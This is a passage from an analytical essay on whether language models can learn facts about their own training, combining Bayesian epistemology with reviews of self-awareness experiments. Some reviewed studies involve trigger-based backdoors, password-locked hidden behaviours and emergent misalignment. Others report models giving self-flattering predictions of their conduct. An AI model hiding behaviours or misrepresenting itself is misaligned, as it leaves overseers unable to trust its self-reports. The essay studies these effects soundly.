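Moretti replies that White misdescribes the evidence. White's calculation starts from the belief that you *seem* to see a hand, but for a dogmatist the evidence is the experience, which presents a hand. Since a real hand can't be a fake one, the experience may make a fake less probable. An externalist could likewise say that introspection presents a model with W, not N. But Bayes' rule would then no longer determine how much introspection should change the model's confidence. Whatever rule the 100 models followed, only 60 of them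 would have been trained on texts from Earth, so if each became more than 60% confident that it was one of the 60, they would be overconfident as a group.

White's result doesn't show that the warrant for believing your hands are real is *based* on warrant for believing they aren't fake. As Silins points out, whenever you have reason to believe you are seeing a hand, you also have reason to believe that you exist, yet the belief about the hand isn't based on the belief about yourself. Moretti thinks this leaves unexplained why confidence that the hand is real can't exceed confidence that it isn't fake. The limit on W leaves the same question open. It is compatible with Wright's view that a thinker must be entitled to assume E before relying on W, but doesn't prove it.

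### Formal conditions for transmission failure

Several philosophers have tried to express Wright's account of transmission failure in terms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Formalizations of the Information-Dependence Template* sets out three attempts. Samir Okasha proposed the earliest in 2004. With N as the evidence, W as the premise and E as the conclusion, its conditions are:

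1. If E is assumed, N raises the probability of W.
2. If E is not assumed, N does not raise the probability of W.
3. W entails E.

Together these imply that N doesn't raise the probability of E. But condition 2 is false in the example above, where N raised the probability of W from 6% to 60% without any assumption about E. Moretti argues in *Wright, Okasha and Chandler on transmission failure* (2012) that the condition also seems false in most, if not all, of the cases Wright describes in detail. In one of them, Jones marks a ballot paper in a society where practice elections are as common as real ones. Seeing this doesn't establish that Jones has voted, but it makes that somewhat more likely.

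Jake Chandler's 2010 version adds a threshold for reasonable belief. Evidence warrants a claim if it raises the claim's probability and takes it above the threshold. Transmission fails if the evidence warrants the premise but doesn't raise the probability of the conclusion. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the model gives Earth a prior probability of 95%. N then takes W from 9.5% to 95%, while E stays at 95%. The model gains a warrant for W but no new support for E, which is what Davies and Wright said about Oscar.

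Wright's explanation was that the conclusion needed warrant beforehand. Chandler represents this by requiring E's probability to have been above the threshold already, but that isn't enough to make transmission fail. Suppose someone born in 1970 bought one of the 5,000 tickets in a fair lottery, and people born in other years bought the rest. It is already 99.98% probable that the winner wasn't born in 1970. If the winner's passport gives her birth year as 1980, that conclusion can become even more probable, and the reasoning isn't circular.

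Moretti therefore separates gaining a warrant for the first time from strengthening one. On this version, a first-time warrant fails to transmit exactly when the evidence takes the premise above the threshold and the conclusion was already above it. The condition is precise, but it treats the passport and N alike, although only the passport adds support for the conclusion. Moretti suggests that Wright must have had something stronger in mind, perhaps that the prior warrant for the conclusion is part of what grounds the warrant for the premise. That idea is hard to express in probabilities alone. Chandler, too, is now dissatisfied with the 2010 model, and in *Transmission Failure, AGM Style* criticises it for assuming that a claim's acceptability depends only on its probability.

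The most serious objection comes from Pynn's *The bayesian explanation of transmission failure* (2013), which argues that transmission can fail even when the evidence makes the conclusion *more* probable, and that no revision of the Bayesian explanation can allow for this. Adding a third environment to the example shows how this might happen. Suppose the model's texts may also have come from a planet where there is no water, real or apparent, and nobody has written about any. Earth has a prior of 60%, and Dry Earth and the new planet have 20% each. N rules out the new planet, which raises the probability of E to 75% and that of Dry Earth to 25%. The model is no better able to tell Dry Earth from Earth, and anyone who used W to dismiss Dry Earth would still be arguing in a circle.

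Pynn prefers explanations based on what would have been true in other circumstances. One such explanation could be that the model would have had N even if its texts had come from Dry Earth. One can also keep the probabilities and compare the environments in pairs. Chandler (2013), in *Contrastive confirmation*, defends the Law of Likelihood, on which evidence favours one hypothesis over another if the evidence is more probable given the first. N favours Earth over the planet with no writing about water, but not over Dry Earth. So the model can infer from N that its training data probably contained the word "water", provided it knows something about how models learn words. It can't infer from N whether the writers had encountered water.

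### Evidence from a disposition

Dispositions can be more informative, because some kinds of training make them more likely than others do. Let D be a tendency to choose risky gambles, and suppose a model wants to know whether its developers fine-tuned it on examples of risky choices. In this invented example, 5% of models have had such training. D is present in 90% of those models and in 20% of the rest, so the likelihood ratio is 4.5. Bayes' rule gives:

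P(training | D) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.045 / 0.235 ≈ 0.19

Out of 1,000 models, 50 would have had the training, and 45 of those would have D. Of the other 950, 190 would also have D. So only 45 of the 235 models with D, or about 19%, would have had the training. A model that discovers it likes risk should become almost four times as confident that it had this training, but should still think that it probably didn't.

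Changing the numbers shows what matters most:

| Prior probability of the training | D with the training | D without it | Posterior probability of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 5% |

Making the training certain to produce D hardly raises the probability that a model with D had that training, because most models with D still acquired it in some other way. Making D rarer among other models raises the probability much more. The prior also matters a great deal. Being asked whether it was trained to take risks may itself give a model reason to start with a higher prior, since people probably ask this most often in experiments on such training.

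Further dispositions can add to the evidence. If two dispositions each have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and are independent given the model's training history, the ratios multiply to about 20, and the posterior rises from 19% with one disposition to about 52% with both. But a liking for risky bets and a liking for risky investments are unlikely to be independent, since a model with one will often have the other whatever the cause. Multiplying their ratios would therefore overstate the evidence.

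These calculations assume that the model knows whether it has D. Suppose instead that it reports a liking for risk 80% of the time when it has one and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Its report would then raise the probability of the training to only about 9%. A researcher who tested the model's choices thoroughly could raise it to 19%. Special access to its own dispositions would help the model if it made its reports more accurate, but even perfect knowledge of D would not raise the probability above 19%.

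### When several histories produce the same disposition

The 190 other models with D must have acquired it somehow. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 models learned from stories in which bold characters do well, and that 90 of these have D. In another 100, reinforcement learning rewarded only the best of several attempts, which made long shots worthwhile, and 60 have D. The last 40 models with D had neither kind of training. A model that knows only that it has D should then give these probabilities:

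- 19% to fine-tuning on risky choices
- 38% to the stories
- 26% to the reinforcement learning
- 17% to none of these

The stories were twice as probable as the fine-tuning before the model knew about D, and they still are, because both histories produce D 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, as it was between Earth and Dry Earth, so knowing more precisely that it has D wouldn't help the model choose between them.

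A narrower disposition might be better evidence of how a model was trained. Suppose that 36 of the 45 fine-tuned models with D take risks only when a question offers two labelled options, as their training examples did, while only 9 of the 90 models that learned D from stories have this narrower disposition. A model that finds it has the narrower disposition should consider fine-tuning four times as probable as stories. The model, or a researcher, would have to know that the two histories differ in this way, which is an empirical fact about training.

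If two training histories would have produced exactly the same weights, no such test is possible, and only evidence from outside the model, such as its developers' records, could show which one occurred.

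## Experiments in which language models report facts about their own training

A model that reflects on its concept of water could learn only that its training environment included water, people who had the concept, or some other suitable source. In experiments, models have made much more specific claims that were not in their prompts, such as that they like taking risks or that their training data ended in a certain month.

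A statement like this can be correct for different reasons. Suppose a model says that its developers trained it to be cautious. It may be drawing a conclusion from a disposition, having noticed that it tends to choose cautiously. It may be recalling documents about itself, since developers sometimes put these in the training data. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on texts about the constitution it wrote for the model. Or it may be saying something that is true of most chatbots, in which case it would probably be right even if it knew nothing about itself in particular. Researchers can separate these sources by controlling the training data and by asking the same question about other models:

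| Source of a correct statement | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| The model's own disposition | Train in an unusual tendency using only examples, with no text that describes it |
| Documents about the model | Train on descriptions of a behaviour, with no examples of it |
| Facts true of most models | Ask the same question about AI models in general, or put it to other models |

### Documents about a chatbot

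Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model could act on descriptions from its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of seven made-up chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, was described as answering every question in German, but the training data contained no examples of its answers. The test prompt gave Pangolin's name and a question in English, without mentioning German, so the model had to recall the description to answer in German.

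After training on 300 copies of each description, the model behaved as described in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. Training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead raised the figure to 17%. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine a document saying that the company made Pangolin with another saying that Pangolin spoke German. The best model, Meta's LLaMA-13B, succeeded 9% of the time. Remembering the descriptions was much easier than acting on them, and with enough data even the smallest models could remember them.

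Information that a model recalls in this way is testimony, which can be false. In another experiment, two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots. For some chatbots, the training data also included an unattributed description, which agreed with TechNews 75% of the time. GPT-3 gave TechNews's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots. It had learned to favor TechNews because that outlet usually matched the unattributed descriptions, so it would have repeated TechNews's errors about other chatbots.

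Remembering a document about a model is also different from knowing that one *is* that model. Berglund and colleagues imagine that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. He learns facts about the actor, but not that he is the actor. Their test did not require the model to recognize itself as the chatbot in the documents, because the prompt named the chatbot. A model that says "Anthropic trained me" does need to connect such facts to itself, which developers can teach it to do in later training by rewarding accurate statements about itself.

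In practice, developers often train a model on descriptions and on behaviour together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a model's report about itself comes from. In a small example, Berglund and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B a reward of up to 1 for a positive film review and a further 10 for writing in German, though the prompt was in English. A model already trained on documents about Pangolin was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. A model without that training never found the larger reward. If the first model reported that it tends to write in German, the report could come from the documents, the habit, or both.

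### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn something that is not stated in any of its training documents. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave code names such as "City 50337" to Paris, Tokyo, Lagos, New York and São Paulo. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorised.

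When the researchers then asked which city a code name stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also often pick out a typical local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers checked how often the models gave the same answers for the other code names, and the models consistently gave them more often for the correct code name.

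In another task, each training example was a single flip of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, so a handful of memorised examples would not have been enough. The models often gave wrong answers. But they assigned a higher probability to a bias of 80% when the coin had that bias, and the researchers could use this probability to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models correctly.

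The task closest to a question about training used no code names. Each example contained three pairs of numbers that followed one of two rules, such as "subtract 1" or "multiply by 3". The researchers later asked the models how many rules they had been using, and which ones. GPT-3.5 did poorly, but better than the baseline.

Treutlein and colleagues think a model is unlikely to answer such questions by recalling its training examples and reasoning from them, because GPT-3.5 did worse when they put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt. It probably worked out which city was which during training. If so, the model could not retrace the steps that led to its answer, but the answer still depended on evidence. If the researchers had used distances from Madrid, the model would have had reason to say "Madrid".

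The model learned from the distances that City 50337 was in France. It could not have learned this through McKinsey's deduction, just as Evans could not deduce who Julius was.

### Tendencies that no document describes

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, applied the same idea to a model's own behaviour. They fine-tuned models on examples that always chose a risky option over a safe one. According to Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the examples did not label either option as risky. Lindsey quotes one of the questions, which asked a model to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. The model answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that another model, trained on examples of insecure code, said "The code I write is insecure".

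No document in the training data described the models as risk-seeking, so they could not have copied these answers from it. Models trained to avoid risk reported the opposite tendency, so the answers were not descriptions of chatbots in general. The remaining possible sources are the risk-seeking disposition itself or something else that the training produced along with it.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, looked for more detailed reports. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each decision-maker had five random weights between −100 and 100, which set how much features such as ceiling height counted for or against an option. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without including the weights. They then used each model's new choices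 to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked it in separate conversations to state those weights as numbers.

The stated and learned weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For the original models, which had not seen the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers also trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

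This extra training also improved the models' reports about decision-makers who had never appeared in the fine-tuning data, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. That result is harder to interpret, because if a model has to guess which cereal Jean Valjean would buy, its choices and its stated weights may both come from widely shared ideas about people like him. In that case, a different model might have predicted the weights just as well.

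Even in the main experiment, the weights belonged to characters the models were playing, so knowing that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings may be more like knowing that City 50337 is Paris than like knowing one's own preferences. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting, and they accept that fine-tuning may have given the models both the weights and a separate tendency to state them correctly.

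Models can learn to follow restrictions without becoming better at describing them. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to leave certain ingredients out of its recipes raised its compliance from 4% to 90%. But when the researchers asked it to list its restrictions, it scored 0.16 out of 5, down from 0.48 before the training, and its list gave the impression that it had hardly any. It did better on other questions about what it would avoid, so it still had some access to what it had learned.

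### From a tendency to its cause

A model that correctly describes itself as risk-seeking is not reporting a fact about its training, because several kinds of training can make a model risk-seeking.

The same problem arises with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in general. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did. Models trained on trivia gave themselves an average harmfulness score of 0.62, compared with 0.36 for those trained on code. The trivia models also chose harmful options more often in a test of their intentions, averaging 0.92 against 0.19, so the ratings reflected a real difference between the two groups. But a model could not infer whether it had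 been trained on trivia or code just from the fact that it was fairly harmful.

The models' self-descriptions changed again after further training to realign them. Accurate descriptions of present dispositions should change in this way, but this limits what they can reveal about the past. If realignment removed every trace of the harmful tendency, a model could not tell from its dispositions that it had ever been harmful.

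### A single added vector

Wang and colleagues repeated the risk experiment with Google's Gemma 3 12B and examined what the training had changed. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights. The adapter added nearly the same vector to the model's internal activity whatever text the model was processing. The researchers then trained a single vector directly, without an adapter, and adding it worked at least as well. The model described itself as risky or safe according to the choices used to train the vector. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that one vector could reproduce the full effect, and that different areas of behaviour needed different vectors.

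Lindsey thinks this suggests that models learn about their tendencies partly through a mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the model already has a general representation of risk, and that the vector pushes the model in that direction. They found that a vector for safe behaviour favoured words including "cautious" and "lowering". Such a vector might make the model choose cautiously and also make it more likely to call itself cautious, without the self-description depending on the choices. The model would then resemble Lindsey's example of a network that says it is thinking about love only because the word has become likely.

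Adding the vector and asking the model about somebody else, such as a typical investor, could help decide between these readings. If the model also described that person as cautious, its answer about itself would be poor evidence that it had detected anything about itself.

Training might make a model choose riskily and also make it say "risk-seeking", without the model inferring anything from its disposition. This may not matter much to someone trying to find out how the model was trained. They could still draw an inference from the answer, because a model trained this way is more likely to give it than a model with no such training.

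Wang and colleagues also tested a tendency that is harder to describe. Betley and colleagues had trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then asked them whether they had such a trigger. When Wang and colleagues repeated this with Gemma, it learned to respond to the trigger almost perfectly but became worse at reporting that it had one. One might expect this if the successful reports came from a general push towards the idea of risk, because such a push would contain no information about whether the model's liking for risk depended on a trigger. The result isn't conclusive, since Betley and colleagues had more success with the same task.

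### Self-descriptions that would suit any model

The models in these experiments had just received strong and unusual training. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, instead studied models as companies release them. They tested nine models from six companies, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one test, they measured how often a model gave up a correct exam answer when a user disagreed, and how this varied between subjects. Others covered demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while carrying out tasks. They then asked the models to predict their own results, and compared these predictions with several others:

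| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation with its behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
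| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models did not predict their own behaviour better than they could by thinking about AI agents in general, as they should have if they had special knowledge of themselves. Their answers correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Showing a model some of its past results improved its predictions, but Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same results, predicted the model's behaviour better than the model did. The largest models were not detectably better than smaller ones, though the study could not rule out a small improvement.

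The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. On tests where a high rate would be harmful, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

In some of these tests, the models were so alike that there was little to know about any one of them in particular. For example, they all found roughly the same exam subjects difficult. But in tests of whether agents broke a policy, nearly all of the reliable variation was specific to individual models, and their self-descriptions were still poor. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned from their training data what AI assistants are usually like, and describe themselves that way.

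This is consistent with the experiments on risk, because the correlations measure whether a model can identify the situations in which it is more likely to do something. A model that accurately reports that it rarely gives in to users, whatever the subject, would score zero. "Risk-seeking" is also an overall description, and the training had made it both accurate and unusual. Still, the flattering answers show that models can be wrong about their overall tendencies too. If a released model reports that its training made it resist pressure from users, it may well be describing chatbots in general, or how its developers would like it to be.

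### Teaching models about themselves

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models. They first measured how each model answered 151 categories of yes-or-no questions, then fine-tuned it to predict how often it would say yes. But this training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. For Qwen2.5-72B, they used categories left out of the training to compare its predictions with the part of its behaviour that came from a bias towards answering yes. The correlation with its current behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.85, but the correlation with its behaviour before fine-tuning was higher, at 0.95, so the model had partly learned to predict how it used to behave.

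The improvement also did not spread reliably to other kinds of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar separately trained models to predict features of single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its descriptions of its general tendencies and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model can predict one answer by starting to produce it, but that no single response shows how often the model does something across many situations.

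Other researchers have built tools to extract such reports. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an adapter trained on a collection of models, each with a known behaviour, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when the user gives a password. Attaching the adapter to a new model is meant to make that model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested this approach on seven hidden behaviours. The adapter revealed some of them but missed others entirely, and it consistently described behaviours the models did not have.

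Their own adapter detected all seven and produced about half as many false reports. It requires the data used to fine-tune the model, so it is most useful to people who already have this data and want to know what the model learned from it. They found that it worked even when a model had become misaligned in ways they would not have expected from the data alone.

An adapter can make a model's reports more accurate by calibrating them against known examples, so a person relying on such a report needs evidence that the calibration still works for that model. The false reports show that a fluent and consistent description isn't enough.

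Even a perfect description of what fine-tuning changed would not establish what the fine-tuning was. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) required reference reports of how fine-tuning had changed a model's safety-related behaviour. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, write these in the first person by comparing answers from before and after fine-tuning. They told it not to speculate about training data, rewards or causes, which was sensible because the answers alone could not have shown what caused the change.

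### When the training data ends

The date of a model's most recent training data, often called its *knowledge cutoff*, is a fact about the training itself. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models for their cutoffs and compared the answers with the dates their developers had given. They also put 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to each model and looked for sudden falls in accuracy. Some models had more than one, possibly because their developers had trained them in stages. These are five of the results:

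| Model | Its own answer | Developer's date | Last sudden fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

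Llama's answer looks like recall because it matches the date its developer published, although the model's knowledge of the news declined earlier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b may have been repeating a fact about a different model, since September 2021 was the right answer for GPT-3.5. OpenChat 3.5, from another developer, gave the same date. People have posted many conversations with early versions of ChatGPT online, so a later model could easily learn that chatbots give this date as their cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest instead that OpenAI may have trained the model to be very cautious about what it claims to know.

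The developers' dates are also an imperfect standard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while later data, such as users' ratings of answers, can contain more recent information. A model's knowledge may therefore extend a few months past the official date. Developers also sometimes put recent information in the instructions a model receives with every conversation, so a correct answer may not come from its training.

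A model might better estimate when its training data ended by considering what it knows. If it can recall events from early 2024 but nothing later, its data probably ended around then. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether models could tell which facts they knew, using 2,226 American economic facts, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. They asked each model to choose the right value from a few options, and separately to choose a value and say whether it knew the answer or was guessing.

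GPT-5 chose correctly 76% of the time on the 1,340 facts that a model could not easily get right by assuming that little had changed. Guessing would have produced about 27%. GPT-5 claimed to know only 38% of the full set, but it chose correctly on 61% of the facts it said it did not know. For example, it said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, but picked the exact figure, $55.51. When the researchers told it to answer as if it were an earlier date, it almost never claimed to know the outcomes, but its accuracy stayed the same.

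Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know many dated as late as early 2023. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, its knowledge of the news extended to 2023, so the apparent cutoff also depends on the kind of fact tested. A model inferring its cutoff from its knowledge would have to allow for this, and for the possibility that its training data covered some periods thinly.

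GPT-5 was more accurate about when its knowledge ended than about which facts it knew. Both its correct answers and its claims to know dropped off after the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. The experiment does not show whether GPT-5 inferred the cutoff from what it could recall or learned the date in training and adjusted its claims to fit.

The most reliable method in these studies was to ask a model questions tied to known dates, check its answers against outside records and find the date after which its accuracy fell. A model with access to the records could do this itself, but it would be using the same evidence as the researchers, and its estimate of its training cutoff could still be wrong by months. Even so, it would have an approximate date, which it could not get from McKinsey's deduction.
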